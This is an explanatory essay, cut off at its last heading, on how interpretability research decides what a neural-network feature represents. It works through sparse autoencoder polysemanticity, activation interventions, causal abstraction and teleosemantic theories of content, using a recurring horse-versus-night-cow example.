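Sparse autoencoders apply a preference for short descriptions on a large scale. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, describe the autoencoder's code as a message from which a receiver rebuilds the activation. The rate is the average number of active features, and the distortion is the average squared error of the reconstruction. They add a third quantity, polysemanticity, which measures how far the autoencoder's directions are from the nearest true concept direction. It is 0 for a feature that points exactly along one concept and 0.5 for a feature halfway between two perpendicular ones. They prove that lowering the permitted polysemanticity can't improve the best achievable rate or distortion and may worsen it.

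To find out when mixing concepts in one feature helps, they study an artificial setting in which the true concepts are perpendicular directions, each either present or absent. Suppose there are three concepts, horse, meadow and building, and an autoencoder with only two features. Horses and meadows each appear in 45% of pictures, and buildings in 40%. Horses and meadows appear together in 35% of pictures, and exactly one of them appears in 20%.

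| The two features | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Horse; meadow | 0.40 |
| Horse; building | 0.45 |
| Meadow; building | 0.45 |
| Horse and meadow combined; building | 0.20 |

An autoencoder that uses its two features for two separate concepts leaves out the third, so its error equals how often the missing concept appears. A feature that combines horse and meadow causes errors only when one appears without the other. On an empty meadow, for example, it fires and adds a horse to the reconstruction. The most accurate two-feature autoencoder therefore contains a feature that mixes horses and meadows, even though the artificial network has a separate direction for each.

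Mencattini and colleagues emphasise that concepts get mixed because they often occur together, and that correlation is at best a rough guide to how often they do. Two concepts that each appear in 80% of pictures, independently of each other, have a correlation of zero. But both appear in 64% of pictures and exactly one appears in only 32%, so combining them can still be advantageous. This mechanism would not combine horses with night cows if the two never appeared in the same picture. It can explain a horse feature that fires on meadows more easily than one that fires on night cows.

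The exact results depend on strong simplifications, including perpendicular concepts and features that are simple sums of concepts. But in this setting we know the right answer, and the shortest accurate code does not recover it. So minimising description length does not guarantee that we find the directions the network uses.

Nobody knows the true concepts in real language models, so researchers rely on substitute measures of interpretability. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine of them on public autoencoders for Google's Gemma. They compared pairs in which one autoencoder had lower rate or distortion than the other and was no higher on either. They expected this more efficient autoencoder to be at least as polysemantic. AutoInterp, which uses a language model to write and judge labels, gave the opposite ranking for 89% of pairs of one type of autoencoder, compared with 50% expected by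 chance. The best measure, based on simple probes, did so for 35%.

This is weaker evidence against AutoInterp than the percentage makes it seem. The theorem is about the least polysemantic autoencoder possible within given limits on rate and distortion, and a real autoencoder may be far from that optimum. A badly trained autoencoder can be less accurate, less sparse and more polysemantic than another, and even a perfect measure would then rank them in the "wrong" order. Mencattini and colleagues themselves present the audit as a sign of misalignment, not a definitive measurement of interpretability.

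## Can interventions on the network settle it?

Records of what makes a direction fire fit "horse" and "horse or cow at night" equally well. But a researcher can also change the activation, run the remaining layers, and see how the output changes. The firing looks like a mistake if the later layers treat a cow at night as a horse, but not if they use the same firing to recognise a cow.

### Three ways to change an activation

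Write **v** for the disputed direction, scaled to length 1, and **a** for the activation on some picture, so that the reading is **v**·**a**. Ablation takes the reading away:

**a**′ = **a** − (**v**·**a**)**v**

The later layers then receive an activation whose reading on **v** is 0. Some researchers use the direction's average reading instead, because 0 may be an unusual value for it.

Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction:

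**a**′ = **a** + α**v**

Activation patching borrows the reading from a second picture. The researcher runs the network on a source picture and stores its activation **s** at some layer. They then run the network on a base picture, stop at the same layer, and swap in the source's reading:

**a**′ = **a** + (**v**·**s** − **v**·**a**)**v**

Finally, they let the run finish and compare its output with that of a normal run. The same procedure works for a single unit or a whole layer.

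With the direction (1, 0) and the activation (3, 1), ablation gives (0, 1) and steering by 2 gives (5, 1). Patching from a source with the activation (0.5, 4) gives (0.5, 1). The second coordinate stays at 1 because it is perpendicular to the direction. These interventions also change the readings on any direction that overlaps with the edited one. If the horse and cow directions have a dot product of 0.3 and only the cow feature is active, at a value of 1, then ablating the horse direction lowers the cow reading to 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

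### What each account predicts

One commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* suggested that a label like "Golden Gate Bridge" is shorthand for predictions about interventions, such as what the model will get wrong if we ablate the feature or what it will talk about if we amplify it. A small invented network shows which of these predictions differ between the accounts of the night cow.

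Let h be 1 when the disputed direction fires and 0 otherwise, and define d the same way for a second direction that responds to the cow's horns. A horse gives h = 1 and d = 0, a night cow gives h = 1 and d = 1, and an empty field gives 0 for both. The later layers use h and d to compute a horse score and a cow score, which they could do in at least four ways.

| | Mistake, unchecked | Mistake, overruled | Two uses, sorted downstream | One disjunctive content, unsorted |
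|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse score | h | max(0, h − d) | max(0, h − d) | h/2 |
| Cow score | 0 | d | max(0, h + d − 1) | h/2 |
| **Picture and intervention** | | | | |
| Night cow, no intervention | Horse | Cow | Cow | Half and half |
| Night cow, disputed direction ablated | Neither | Cow | Neither | Neither |
| Night cow, horn direction ablated | Horse | Horse | Horse | Half and half |
| Empty field, steered along disputed direction | Horse | Horse | Horse | Half and half |
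| Horse, disputed reading patched in from a night cow | Horse | Horse | Horse | Half and half |

A mistaken horse feature leads to horse-specific outputs unless something overrules it. Wentworth's image generator, which fills in a cow at night as a horse, belongs in the first column. A polysemantic feature leads to the right answer because other directions show which of its uses applies. In the last column, nothing distinguishes the cases, so the network divides its probability between them even when the input is a horse. The commenter who proposed the flashlight test also had this case in mind. He thought that if the network assigns equal probability to brown fur and black-and-white patches, the feature may simply mean "horse or cow at night".

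Steering, a popular way to show what a direction does, separates only the last account from the others here. A network that draws a horse in an empty field when steered may still use the same direction to recognise cows when horns are present. Ablating the direction on the night cow is more informative. The network will still answer "cow" if the firing was a mistake that other directions outweighed, but not if the later layers depended on the firing to reach that answer.

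Interventions can also test for some of the other causes of stray firing. If ablating the direction on night cows never changes the output, the firing may be a leak too weak to affect the next layer, or the network may not use the direction at all. Another part of the network may also compensate for the ablation, so a null result needs further checks.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property:

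1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use.** The network uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** It is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to represent the property wrongly.

She then used probes to turn each criterion into a test. In her invented example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects it treated "waltzes" as a verb.

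The test for information is the familiar one: a probe for parts of speech has to do well enough on fresh sentences.

To test for use, the researcher changes the activation so that the probe becomes less certain. Harding calls this ablation, although it need not set anything to zero. If g is the probe, **a** the original activation and **a**′ the altered one, the entropy of the probe's answer has to rise:

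H(g(**a**′)) > H(g(**a**))

This must hold for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for how the later layers extract the property. Probes for other properties should give nearly the same answers as before. The network's output must then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If the model uses information about singular and plural, removing it should bring the two closer to 50% each. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would change the output but provide no evidence that the model had used that information.

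To test for misrepresentation, the researcher pushes the probes' answers towards the true label, "noun" for "waltzes", and again leaves other properties alone. If BERT then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the suspicion was justified.

Suppose we apply this last test to the night cow by pushing the activation towards "no horse". If the network in the first column of the table stops answering "horse", its output improves. The network that separates the two uses downstream loses its correct answer, so its output gets worse. Harding's test can therefore distinguish a mistaken feature from a polysemantic one in at least some networks.

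However, the researcher has to supply both the property and the measure of good output. Someone who starts with the property "horse or cow at night" finds that the true label for a cow at night is already "yes", so there is nothing to correct. Answering "horse" is a failure if the task is to name the animal, but it is as good as "cow" if the task is to warn drivers about large animals on the road. In that case, pushing the activation towards "no horse" could do harm. Harding accepts that her notion of representation is relative to a task, and she stipulates the task.

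Harding also discusses several practical limits. Nobody can train a probe for every other property that an intervention might disturb. One existing method repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes the part of the activation it uses, until no linear probe succeeds. A nonlinear probe may still succeed afterwards, and the removal may have altered other properties. An intervention can also produce an activation unlike any the network normally computes, and the resulting output may tell us little about normal operation. If two properties are so closely correlated that we can't change one without the other, she allows that it may be indeterminate which one the network represents.

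She points out that although patching between inputs seems to avoid the need for probes, we can treat a patched activation as correct information about a noun only if we already know that the network represented that noun correctly in the source sentence. This is awkward if we are patching to find out what counts as a correct representation.

### Does a representation have to be able to be wrong?

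Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses criteria similar to Harding's first two and drops the third. For him, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Harding wants correct representation to help explain success and misrepresentation to help explain failure. Yetman replies with an example about drivers using maps of Toronto. A driver who mistakes south for north when orienting an accurate map will reliably get lost. Another driver who uses only the highways will do well with a map that gets everything except the highways wrong. Accuracy alone therefore explains neither success nor failure. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state, and that nobody can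 know something false.

The map examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together, but Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible, and she allows that an error won't always harm the output. The bad map meets this criterion because it is wrong about the side streets. Yetman also asks a different question, whether language models have representations at all, and stays neutral about what they represent. His conditions don't select "horse" over "horse or cow at night", since the direction carries information about both and could enable behaviour related to both.

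### Matching a network to an algorithm

Harding's tests each cover one property, while causal abstraction compares the network's internal steps with those of a whole algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposed it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, partly to avoid "just-so" stories unconnected to a model's internal workings.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the same relation holds within each pair. Two identical shapes next to two identical faces get a "yes", and so do two different shapes next to two different faces. Two identical shapes next to two different faces get a "no". A natural algorithm has three steps:

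- B₁: do the objects in the first pair match?
- B₂: do the objects in the second pair match?
- C: do B₁ and B₂ have the same value?

To test whether a network implements this algorithm, a researcher picks the part of the network that might correspond to B₂ and makes the same swap in the algorithm and the network. Suppose both pairs in the base input match, so the answer is "yes", but the second pair in the source input doesn't match. In the algorithm, replacing B₂'s value with its value from the source input changes the answer to "no". The researcher replaces the activations in the chosen part of the network with those from the same source input and checks whether the network's answer changes too. If the network and the algorithm give the same answer after every such swap, including swaps of B₁ alone and of B₁ and B₂ together, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. When the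 match is imperfect, researchers report the share of swaps on which the two give the same answer, called interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which the correspondence is easy to see. Two of its units compute max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃), where x₃ and x₄ are the inputs in the second pair. If these inputs are equal, both units are 0. Otherwise exactly one is positive, so the two units together encode the value of B₂. The correspondence is harder to find in trained networks. In one that had learned the task, researchers found no set of units that corresponded to the algorithm's variables, but they found a match after rotating the layer's coordinate axes.

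On this approach, B₂ means "the second pair match" because of its causal role in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs already stand for particular shapes and faces, and the output for "yes" or "no". They set aside how the inputs and outputs get that content and consider only what lies between them.

### A rival circuit with the error built in

Now suppose there are ten kinds of face, which gives 100 ordered pairs, and the network handles all but one correctly. When it sees a frown followed by a scowl, the part that corresponds to B₂ goes into the state it normally has for matching faces, and the network gives the wrong answer. It seems natural to say that this part misrepresents the two faces as the same.

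But we can write a rival algorithm whose middle variable, B₂*, has the value "same" for matching faces and also for a frown followed by a scowl. If a researcher patches in all 100 second pairs, the original algorithm predicts the network's answer 99 times and the rival predicts it 100 times. By the definition of causal abstraction, the network implements the rival and only approximately implements the original. If B₂* means "matching, or a frown and then a scowl", its value is correct for every pair.

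Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that, for these intermediate states, the possibility of misrepresentation seems to depend on giving some causal abstractions priority over others that may be more accurate. The disjunction problem therefore returns even with complete causal information. In the horse network with an unchecked mistake, patching the reading from a cow at night into an empty field produces the answer "horse". An algorithm whose variable is "horse or cow at night" predicts this answer, but one whose variable is "horse" wrongly predicts no change, because the source picture contains no horse.

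This comparison assumes that the output "horse" means horse. If it does, the output is false of the cow under both algorithms, and they differ only about where the error occurred. On the mistaken-horse account, it occurred before or when the direction fired. On the disjunctive account, the direction was right, and the later layers made the error when they went from "horse or cow at night" to "horse". Without the assumption, someone could also reinterpret the output as "horse or cow at night", and the network would have made no error.

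Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for sometimes preferring the less accurate algorithm. First, the larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it, which would be a different kind of evidence. Second, simpler algorithms may better predict what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, which is usually what we want to know. For example, a child who has learned to compare relations should manage the task with arrows pointing up and down as well as with faces.

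This second reason works well for isolated errors. If the network's trouble with frowns and scowls is a fluke, the original algorithm will do about as well as its rival on new kinds of face. But if night cows nearly always make the horse direction fire, "horse or cow at night" will predict its response to new night cows better than "horse" will. So if we prefer the algorithm that predicts best, we will count rare mistakes as mistakes and regular ones as part of the content, just as we did with best-fit labels. Simplicity alone doesn't help much either, since how simple an algorithm is depends on the language we write it in.

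### Fodor's lesion test

Fodor's own solution to the disjunction problem also relies on causal dependence. According to the theory of asymmetric dependence he proposed in *Psychosemantics*, cows can trigger the horse symbol only because horses do, whereas horses would still trigger it if cows didn't, and this asymmetry is why the symbol means "horse". If it meant "horse or cow at night", neither connection would depend on the other.

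This suggests a lesion test for networks, in which we break the connection between horses and the direction and check whether night cows still make the direction fire. We then break the connection for night cows and check horses. For example, suppose the direction's reading is 0.6 times the strength of a horse-like outline plus 0.4 times the strength of a mane, with a threshold of 0.5. A horse has both at strength 1, while a night cow has only the outline.

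| Change to the network | Horse | Night cow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0, fires | 0.6, fires |
| Remove the outline connection | 0.4, silent | 0, silent |
| Remove the mane connection | 0.6, fires | 0.6, fires |
| Raise the threshold to 0.7 | 1.0, fires | 0.6, silent |
| Change the mane weight from 0.4 to −0.4 | 0.2, silent | 0.6, fires |

Removing connections reveals no asymmetry, because each removal affects the responses to cows and horses alike. Raising the threshold stops the response to cows but not to horses, which fits a horse feature. Reversing the mane weight stops the response to horses but not to cows, so under that change the response to cows doesn't depend on the response to horses. The result therefore depends on which changes count as fair ways to stop a response. One could choose the change that departs least from the actual network, but it isn't obvious how to compare a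 higher threshold with a reversed weight.

Another standard objection is that the theory may select a nearer cause than the horse. Horses make this direction fire only through their outline, so if the outline stopped making it fire, horses would stop too. But if horses no longer produced that outline, a statue with the same outline would still make the direction fire. The horse connection therefore depends on the outline connection, and the theory implies that the direction should mean the outline. Fodor replied that horses trigger the symbol through indefinitely many appearances, none of which is essential. This is more plausible for a person than for the direction in the example, which horses can trigger only through the outline.

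Critics also complain that the theory doesn't explain why cows would trigger the horse symbol only because horses do, and not the other way round. The obvious explanation, that people sometimes mistake cows for horses, already assumes that the symbol means "horse".

### Patches that succeed for the wrong reason

An intervention can seem to confirm a feature that the network doesn't normally use. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described such an illusion for activation patching. It arises when a direction combines two parts of the activation, one that tracks a property but doesn't affect the output and another that could affect the output but normally stays constant.

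Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for horses and 0 for everything else, but no later layer depends on it. The second coordinate is 0 for every picture, although any positive value would make the network answer "horse". The network normally uses a third coordinate to recognise horses. A researcher tests the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which has a length of about 1. The reading along this direction is 0.71 for a horse and 0 for an empty field. Patching the horse's reading into the empty field changes each of the first two coordinates to 0.5, so the network answers "horse".

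The direction carries information about horses, and patching it changes the answer in the expected way, yet it plays no part in how the network recognises a horse. Patching the first coordinate alone has no effect on the output. Patching the second alone has no effect either, because its value is 0 in both pictures. A researcher can therefore expose the illusion by patching each coordinate separately, at least in a case this simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the literature also contains replies to some of these criticisms of causal methods.

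### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues identified a more general problem. Most work on causal abstraction assumes that linear changes of coordinates, such as rotating a layer's axes, are enough, but the definition allows any reversible change, however complicated. Sutter and colleagues proved that without a restriction on these changes, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that there are countably many possible inputs, each layer preserves all the information in the input, every layer can still lead to every output, and the network has room for the algorithm's variables.

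They tested this on a three-layer network that solved the same-or-different task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the match between network and algorithm was much worse in the third layer, but with nonlinear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. Nonlinear maps also gave an interchange intervention accuracy above 80% on networks with random settings that had not learned anything.

Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each test sentence names two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The algorithm's middle variable records the order in which the names occur.

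| Pythia models | Can they do the task? | Match with a nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes, random settings | No | 100% |
| 31 and 70 million parameters, trained | No | Possible, but less accurate than with random settings |
| 410 million parameters, throughout training | Only from about step 3,000 | Nearly perfect at every stage with an eight-layer map |

Linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the largest model had finished training. A random network can't have learned an algorithm for finding the recipient, so the 100% match must come largely from the flexibility of the map. The same concern had earlier led researchers to keep probes simple, but Sutter and colleagues note that they never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

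The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. It doesn't show that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. One algorithm for the same-or-different task first copies an object into its middle variable. Accuracy for this algorithm stayed at about 50% even with nonlinear maps, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their maps.

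Geiger and colleagues accept that every such network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, since the right manipulations would let us control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that this makes every algorithm a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network does with new inputs, and they expect an algorithm to do this only if its variables correspond to parts of how the network itself works. This gives some support to linear maps, although they don't claim that linear maps are always right.

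For the night cow, we can write two algorithms that always give the same answer. One has separate variables for "horse" and "cow at night" and answers "horse" if either is true. The other has a single variable for "horse or cow at night". If the network also gives the same answers and meets the theorem's other conditions, then for each algorithm, some nonlinear map will match the network to it. Allowing only linear maps could reveal whether the network represents the two cases separately, but we would need an independent reason to trust that restriction.

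### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even very small systems may have more than one circuit explanation. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that many algorithms can match the same network. Geiger and colleagues give an example based on the same-or-different task. The original circuit computes B₁ and B₂ and compares them. A second circuit computes D₁, whether the first pair match, and works out D₂, the final answer, from all four inputs at once. It has no component for whether the second pair match. If each input is 0 or 1, the two circuits agree on all sixteen combinations.

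However, D₁ and D₂ have the same value exactly when the second pair match. We can therefore calculate B₂ from them, and a reversible change of coordinates turns the second circuit into the first. If we allow this change, the second circuit implements the first and seems to represent whether the second pair match. But to set B₁ alone, a researcher has to replace two of the second circuit's functions at once. This makes it harder to believe that the circuit really has a part for B₁, although Geiger and colleagues see nothing wrong with the mapping if control is the only criterion.

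Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter standard. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the model's activations at each layer. They argue that the ideal explanation by this standard is unique. The standard would rule out many circuits that reach the right output by the wrong steps. It can't be used to decide between the mistaken-horse account and the disjunctive account, because the activations in every layer are the same on both.

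### Is interpretability "mostly correlative"?

Wentworth's remark in April 2025 that interpretability methods are "mostly correlative" was too broad even then. Researchers had been using activation patching on language models since at least 2020, and had applied causal methods to arithmetic, syntax, factual recall and many other tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable. But a definition partly expresses what a field aims for, and doesn't show how often researchers achieve it.

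The remark is much more accurate about labels, which the main automatic pipelines still base largely on records of when features fire. Researchers often steer or ablate a feature after naming it, but the name usually comes from correlations, and the intervention only tests whether the feature has a related effect.

Causal methods also rely on the researcher for some of their labels. To test an algorithm with a "horse" variable, a researcher must set that variable's value for every source picture, including those of cows at night. If they set it to "no horse" for a night cow and the patched network outputs "horse", the swap counts against the algorithm. Setting it to "horse" makes the same swap count in the algorithm's favour, but the variable then also covers cows at night.

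## Can training history or later correction say what a feature is for?

An intervention shows how later layers use a feature's firing, but it doesn't show what the right answer is for a cow at night. Teleosemantics is an attempt to find that answer in the system's history. Its standard example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function and the noise is a by-product, so a heart is malfunctioning if it stops pumping but not if it pumps silently.

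According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the most common account of such functions defines an item's function as whatever earlier items of its type did that led natural selection to favour them. So a pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, who both published teleological theories in 1984, applied this idea to mental states. If a state has the function of occurring when a horse is present, it is wrong when it occurs without one. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) also points out that information alone gives no standard for calling a state wrong.

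Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue applies the idea to networks. If training optimised a vector to fire exactly when horses are present, the vector represents horses, even if the optimisation was imperfect and the vector sometimes fires on cows. Researchers would then have to find out what training selected the vector for, as well as what makes it fire. Wentworth doesn't necessarily think this is the right approach, but he values it because it allows for misrepresentation at all, which suggests that the problem has a solution.

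Unlike natural selection, training usually adjusts a single network rather than choosing among many that reproduce. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) nevertheless treats it as artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in lowering the loss, a measure of the network's errors. The philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory doesn't require reproduction either. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) explains that Shea recognises three processes that can stabilise a behaviour: natural selection, a contribution to the survival of one organism or system, and learning from feedback. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to stabilise the behaviour.

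### Dretske's learning period

Fred Dretske's later theory, from the 1980s, also relies on learning. Roughly, a state represents horses if learning gave it control over some behaviour because it indicated horses. For Dretske, a state indicates horses only if the probability of a horse, given the state, is 1, so errors can occur only after the learning period or in a different environment.

Suppose that during training a direction fires on 1,000 horses and 20 cows at night. The probability of a horse, given a firing, is 1,000/1,020, or about 0.98. Strict indication requires a probability of 1, so the direction indicates "horse or cow at night" but not "horse". If training had included no cows at night, the probability of each would be 1 and the direction would indicate both. Strict indication therefore doesn't select "horse" over "horse or cow at night" in either case.

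In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) argues that Dretske faces a dilemma. Real learners make mistakes while they learn, so strict indication is unrealistic. But if we accept a weaker correlation, a state that makes a bird peck will correlate to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, and nothing picks out one of them as what the state represents. Buckner also objects that people and animals never stop learning, so their learning period has no clear end. This second objection matters less for a network whose developers freeze its weights at a known date.

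### Which feedback counts?

A network's function also depends on what its training rewarded. Williams gives the example of a language model that answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. Suppose the capital moves to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". The model's answer is now a failure if its task is to name the capital, but still a success if its task is to predict the next word.

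Williams argues that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, supports the second description. The loss compares the predicted word with the actual next word and adds no penalty if a likely continuation is false. Later fine-tuning on human preferences differs because people judge answers partly by their meaning.

Pre-training rewards a language model for predicting the next word, so it does not reliably train a horse feature to indicate that a horse is present. In a story whose narrator mistakes a cow for a horse, the next word may well be "horse", and a feature that helps to predict it lowers the loss. Image classifiers have a similar limitation, because their training rewards agreement with the annotators' labels, which are usually but not always correct.

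When fine-tuning follows pre-training, we also have to decide which period determines a feature's function. Penguins' flippers descend from forelimbs that evolution selected for flight, but flight is no longer their function. Some philosophers therefore hold that only recent selection matters. On that view, a direction that pre-training shaped to detect horses could acquire the content "large animal" if fine-tuning kept it because it helped the network warn drivers about large animals.

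### Measuring what training rewarded

The gradient makes the proposal measurable. Let r_i be the disputed direction's reading on training example i, and L_i the loss on that example. The number

g_i = ∂L_i / ∂r_i

tells us how the loss would change if the reading rose slightly. If g_i is negative, a higher reading would lower the loss, so the example pushes the reading up. If g_i is positive, the example pushes it down.

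Training changes the weights, not individual readings, and a change that raises the reading on one picture may raise it on others. To a first approximation, one training step that covers all the examples changes the reading on picture j by

Δr_j ≈ −η Σ_i g_i k_ij,

where η is the learning rate. The number k_ij measures how far a change in the earlier layers' weights that raises the reading on picture i also raises it on picture j. The formula counts only pushes that act through this reading.

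Suppose that each of 1,000 horses has a gradient of −0.4 and each of 20 night cows has a gradient of +0.4. If the earlier layers can't tell night cows from horses, k_ij is the same for every pair, and only the sum matters:

1,000 × (−0.4) + 20 × 0.4 = −400 + 8 = −392.

The sum is negative, so training raises the reading on all 1,020 pictures, including the night cows. Firing on cows increases the loss every time, but training keeps it because firing on horses reduces the loss far more. This fits the idea that a misfire is an error training left in place.

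Training may raise the reading on cows even if the earlier layers can partly separate the animals. Suppose k_ij is 1 for two pictures of the same kind and c for a horse picture and a night cow picture. The horse pictures then raise the reading on cows with a strength of 400c, while the cow pictures lower it with a strength of 8, so it falls only if c is below 0.02.

These gradients are from one point in training. As the network learns to classify the horses correctly, their gradients shrink. When each has reached −0.008, the horses' total of −8 cancels the cows' +8, and the readings stop changing. A researcher who looked only at the total for the finished network would see a value near zero. The gradient for each night cow would still be positive, so it is better to record each example's gradient separately, at many points in training.

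This evidence can distinguish between accounts that fit the firing record equally well. In the invented network from the previous section, later layers might treat the disputed firing in four ways. Suppose the correct answer for a night cow is "cow".

| What later layers do with the firing | If the reading on a night cow were slightly lower | Push from night cows |
|---|---|---|
| Treat it as a horse, unchecked | Loss falls | Down |
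| Treat it as a horse, but the horns overrule it | No change | None |
| Use it together with the horns to recognise a cow | Loss rises | Up |
| Divide the probability between horse and cow | Loss rises | Up |

A downward push supports the mistaken-horse account, and an upward push supports the view that firing on night cows is useful. The result depends on the training labels. If annotators had labelled the 20 cows "horse", their gradients would be −0.4 and the sum would be −408. Training would then have reinforced every firing on a night cow, and the direction's function might be to detect whatever the annotators call a horse.

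If no night cows occurred in training, they contribute nothing to the sum. The direction may fire on them later simply because they resemble horses, and training included no case in which that firing helped or hurt. A researcher can compute the gradient for a new picture of a night cow, but must first choose a label for it. The result shows only what training would have done with that picture and label.

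Researchers could try the measurement now on models such as Pythia, whose developers published saved copies from throughout training and the order of the training data. They would have to match the direction across copies, since it may rotate during training. Sutter and colleagues compared Pythia models at different stages, but they measured how well an algorithm matched the network and did not test whether a feature's firings were errors. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have traced a feature through training to test whether its stray firings are misfires. So the numbers above only illustrate how such a test would work and don't describe a real feature.

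### Did training select for horses or for a horse-like outline?

One objection is that selection favours whatever works, so if a direction worked by responding to "horse or cow at night", that is its function. A commenter on the dialogue argued that if nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, evolution never selected against responding to one, and the response to this cow arose in the same way as the response to any particular horse.

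Fodor made a related objection about frogs, which snap at anything small, dark and moving. If all such things in the frog's habitat were flies, snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things were equally useful, and selection couldn't favour one over the other. The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. Ancestral hearts always thumped when they pumped, but only the pumping helped animals survive.

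This reply works well for the 20 night cows with positive gradients. Firing on them raised the loss, so they don't help explain why training kept the direction, and we can exclude them from its function. The reply works less well if there were no night cows in training. Firing helped because the pictures showed horses, and adding "or cow at night" doesn't improve that explanation, which is a reason to leave it out. But if all the horses stood in daylight, "horse in daylight" explains why firing helped as well as "horse" does. We then can't tell from the training history whether the function extends to horses in the dark.

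The reply also doesn't settle which of several causes matters. The direction detected an outline, the outline belonged to a horse, and the label was "horse". All three helped lower the loss, and teleosemantic theories differ on which of them is the content.

Millikan defines a state's content through the systems that use the state, which she calls its consumers. The content is the condition that had to hold for the consumers to succeed in the way that explains why they were selected. A frog's tongue-snapping system helped frogs survive only when there was food where it snapped, so the frog's visual state means that there is frog food. By analogy, the later layers gave the right answer only when the picture showed a horse, so the direction means "horse". Critics object that this method makes contents too specific. An infected fly doesn't help a frog, so perhaps the state means "uninfected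 food". Answering "horse" for a mislabelled horse doesn't lower the loss, so perhaps the direction means "horse with the right label".

Karen Neander looks instead at what the system was able to respond to. A frog's visual system can't detect nutrition, so selection favoured it for responding to things that are small, dark and moving, and Neander takes that to be the content of the response. By the same reasoning, if a network's earlier layers can't distinguish horses from cows at night, the direction means "thing with a horse-like outline", and it is correct for it to fire at a cow. Such a feature can still misfire, for example if interference makes it fire on an empty street.

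Millikan's and Neander's theories can give the same brain state very different meanings, as Paul Pietroski's example of imaginary creatures called kimu shows. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy the sensation, so they climb a hill each morning to see something red, such as the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from predators in the valley called snorf. Under Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf nearby, even though the kimu may know nothing about snorf, while under Neander's it means "red".

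A network could have a feature of the same kind. If every horse in the training set stood in a meadow, a direction that responds only to meadows could survive training because it helps the network answer "horse". Under Millikan's theory the direction means "horse" and misfires on an empty meadow, while under Neander's it means "meadow" and is correct to fire there. "Meadow" is the better interpretation for predicting when the direction will fire, but a researcher who wants to know why the network fails may learn more by comparing its firing with the presence of horses. A complete record of the gradients would not settle which theory is right, because it is consistent with both.

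### Does training act on single directions?

The commenter who imagined perfect object recognition built from bizarrely mixed components also doubted that training puts any pressure on individual components. But the algorithm that trains most networks computes a gradient for every unit. *Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning* (2015) makes such local signals central to its definition of a representation. It defines a representation as a function that is a local solution to an optimisation problem, and in this sense each part of the network has its own optimisation problem.

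The solution that training finds for one unit depends on what the other units do. Responding to a bizarre mixture of inputs can work best for a unit if other units separate the mixture later, and its gradients will then reinforce the response to the whole mixture. A teleosemanticist can accept that the unit has a strange function and that the researcher was wrong to expect an English name for it.

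A more serious difficulty is that every direction has a gradient, whether or not the network uses it as a component. Suppose that slightly raising the first coordinate of an activation lowers the loss by 0.4 per unit, while changing the second has no effect. The direction (1, 0) then has a gradient of −0.4, and the mixed direction (0.71, 0.71), also of length about 1, has a gradient of about −0.28. Training therefore seems to favour both, although the mixture may be an artefact of the method that found it. We can use the gradient to learn how training pushed on a direction only after we have reason to treat that direction as a real component.

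*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes this point more generally. It argues that teleosemantics explains what determines a state's content within a system already organised so that other parts use the state in the right way, though it accepts that natural selection itself doesn't presuppose representation. For a disputed direction, evidence of that use would have to come from interventions on later layers.

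### A network without a history

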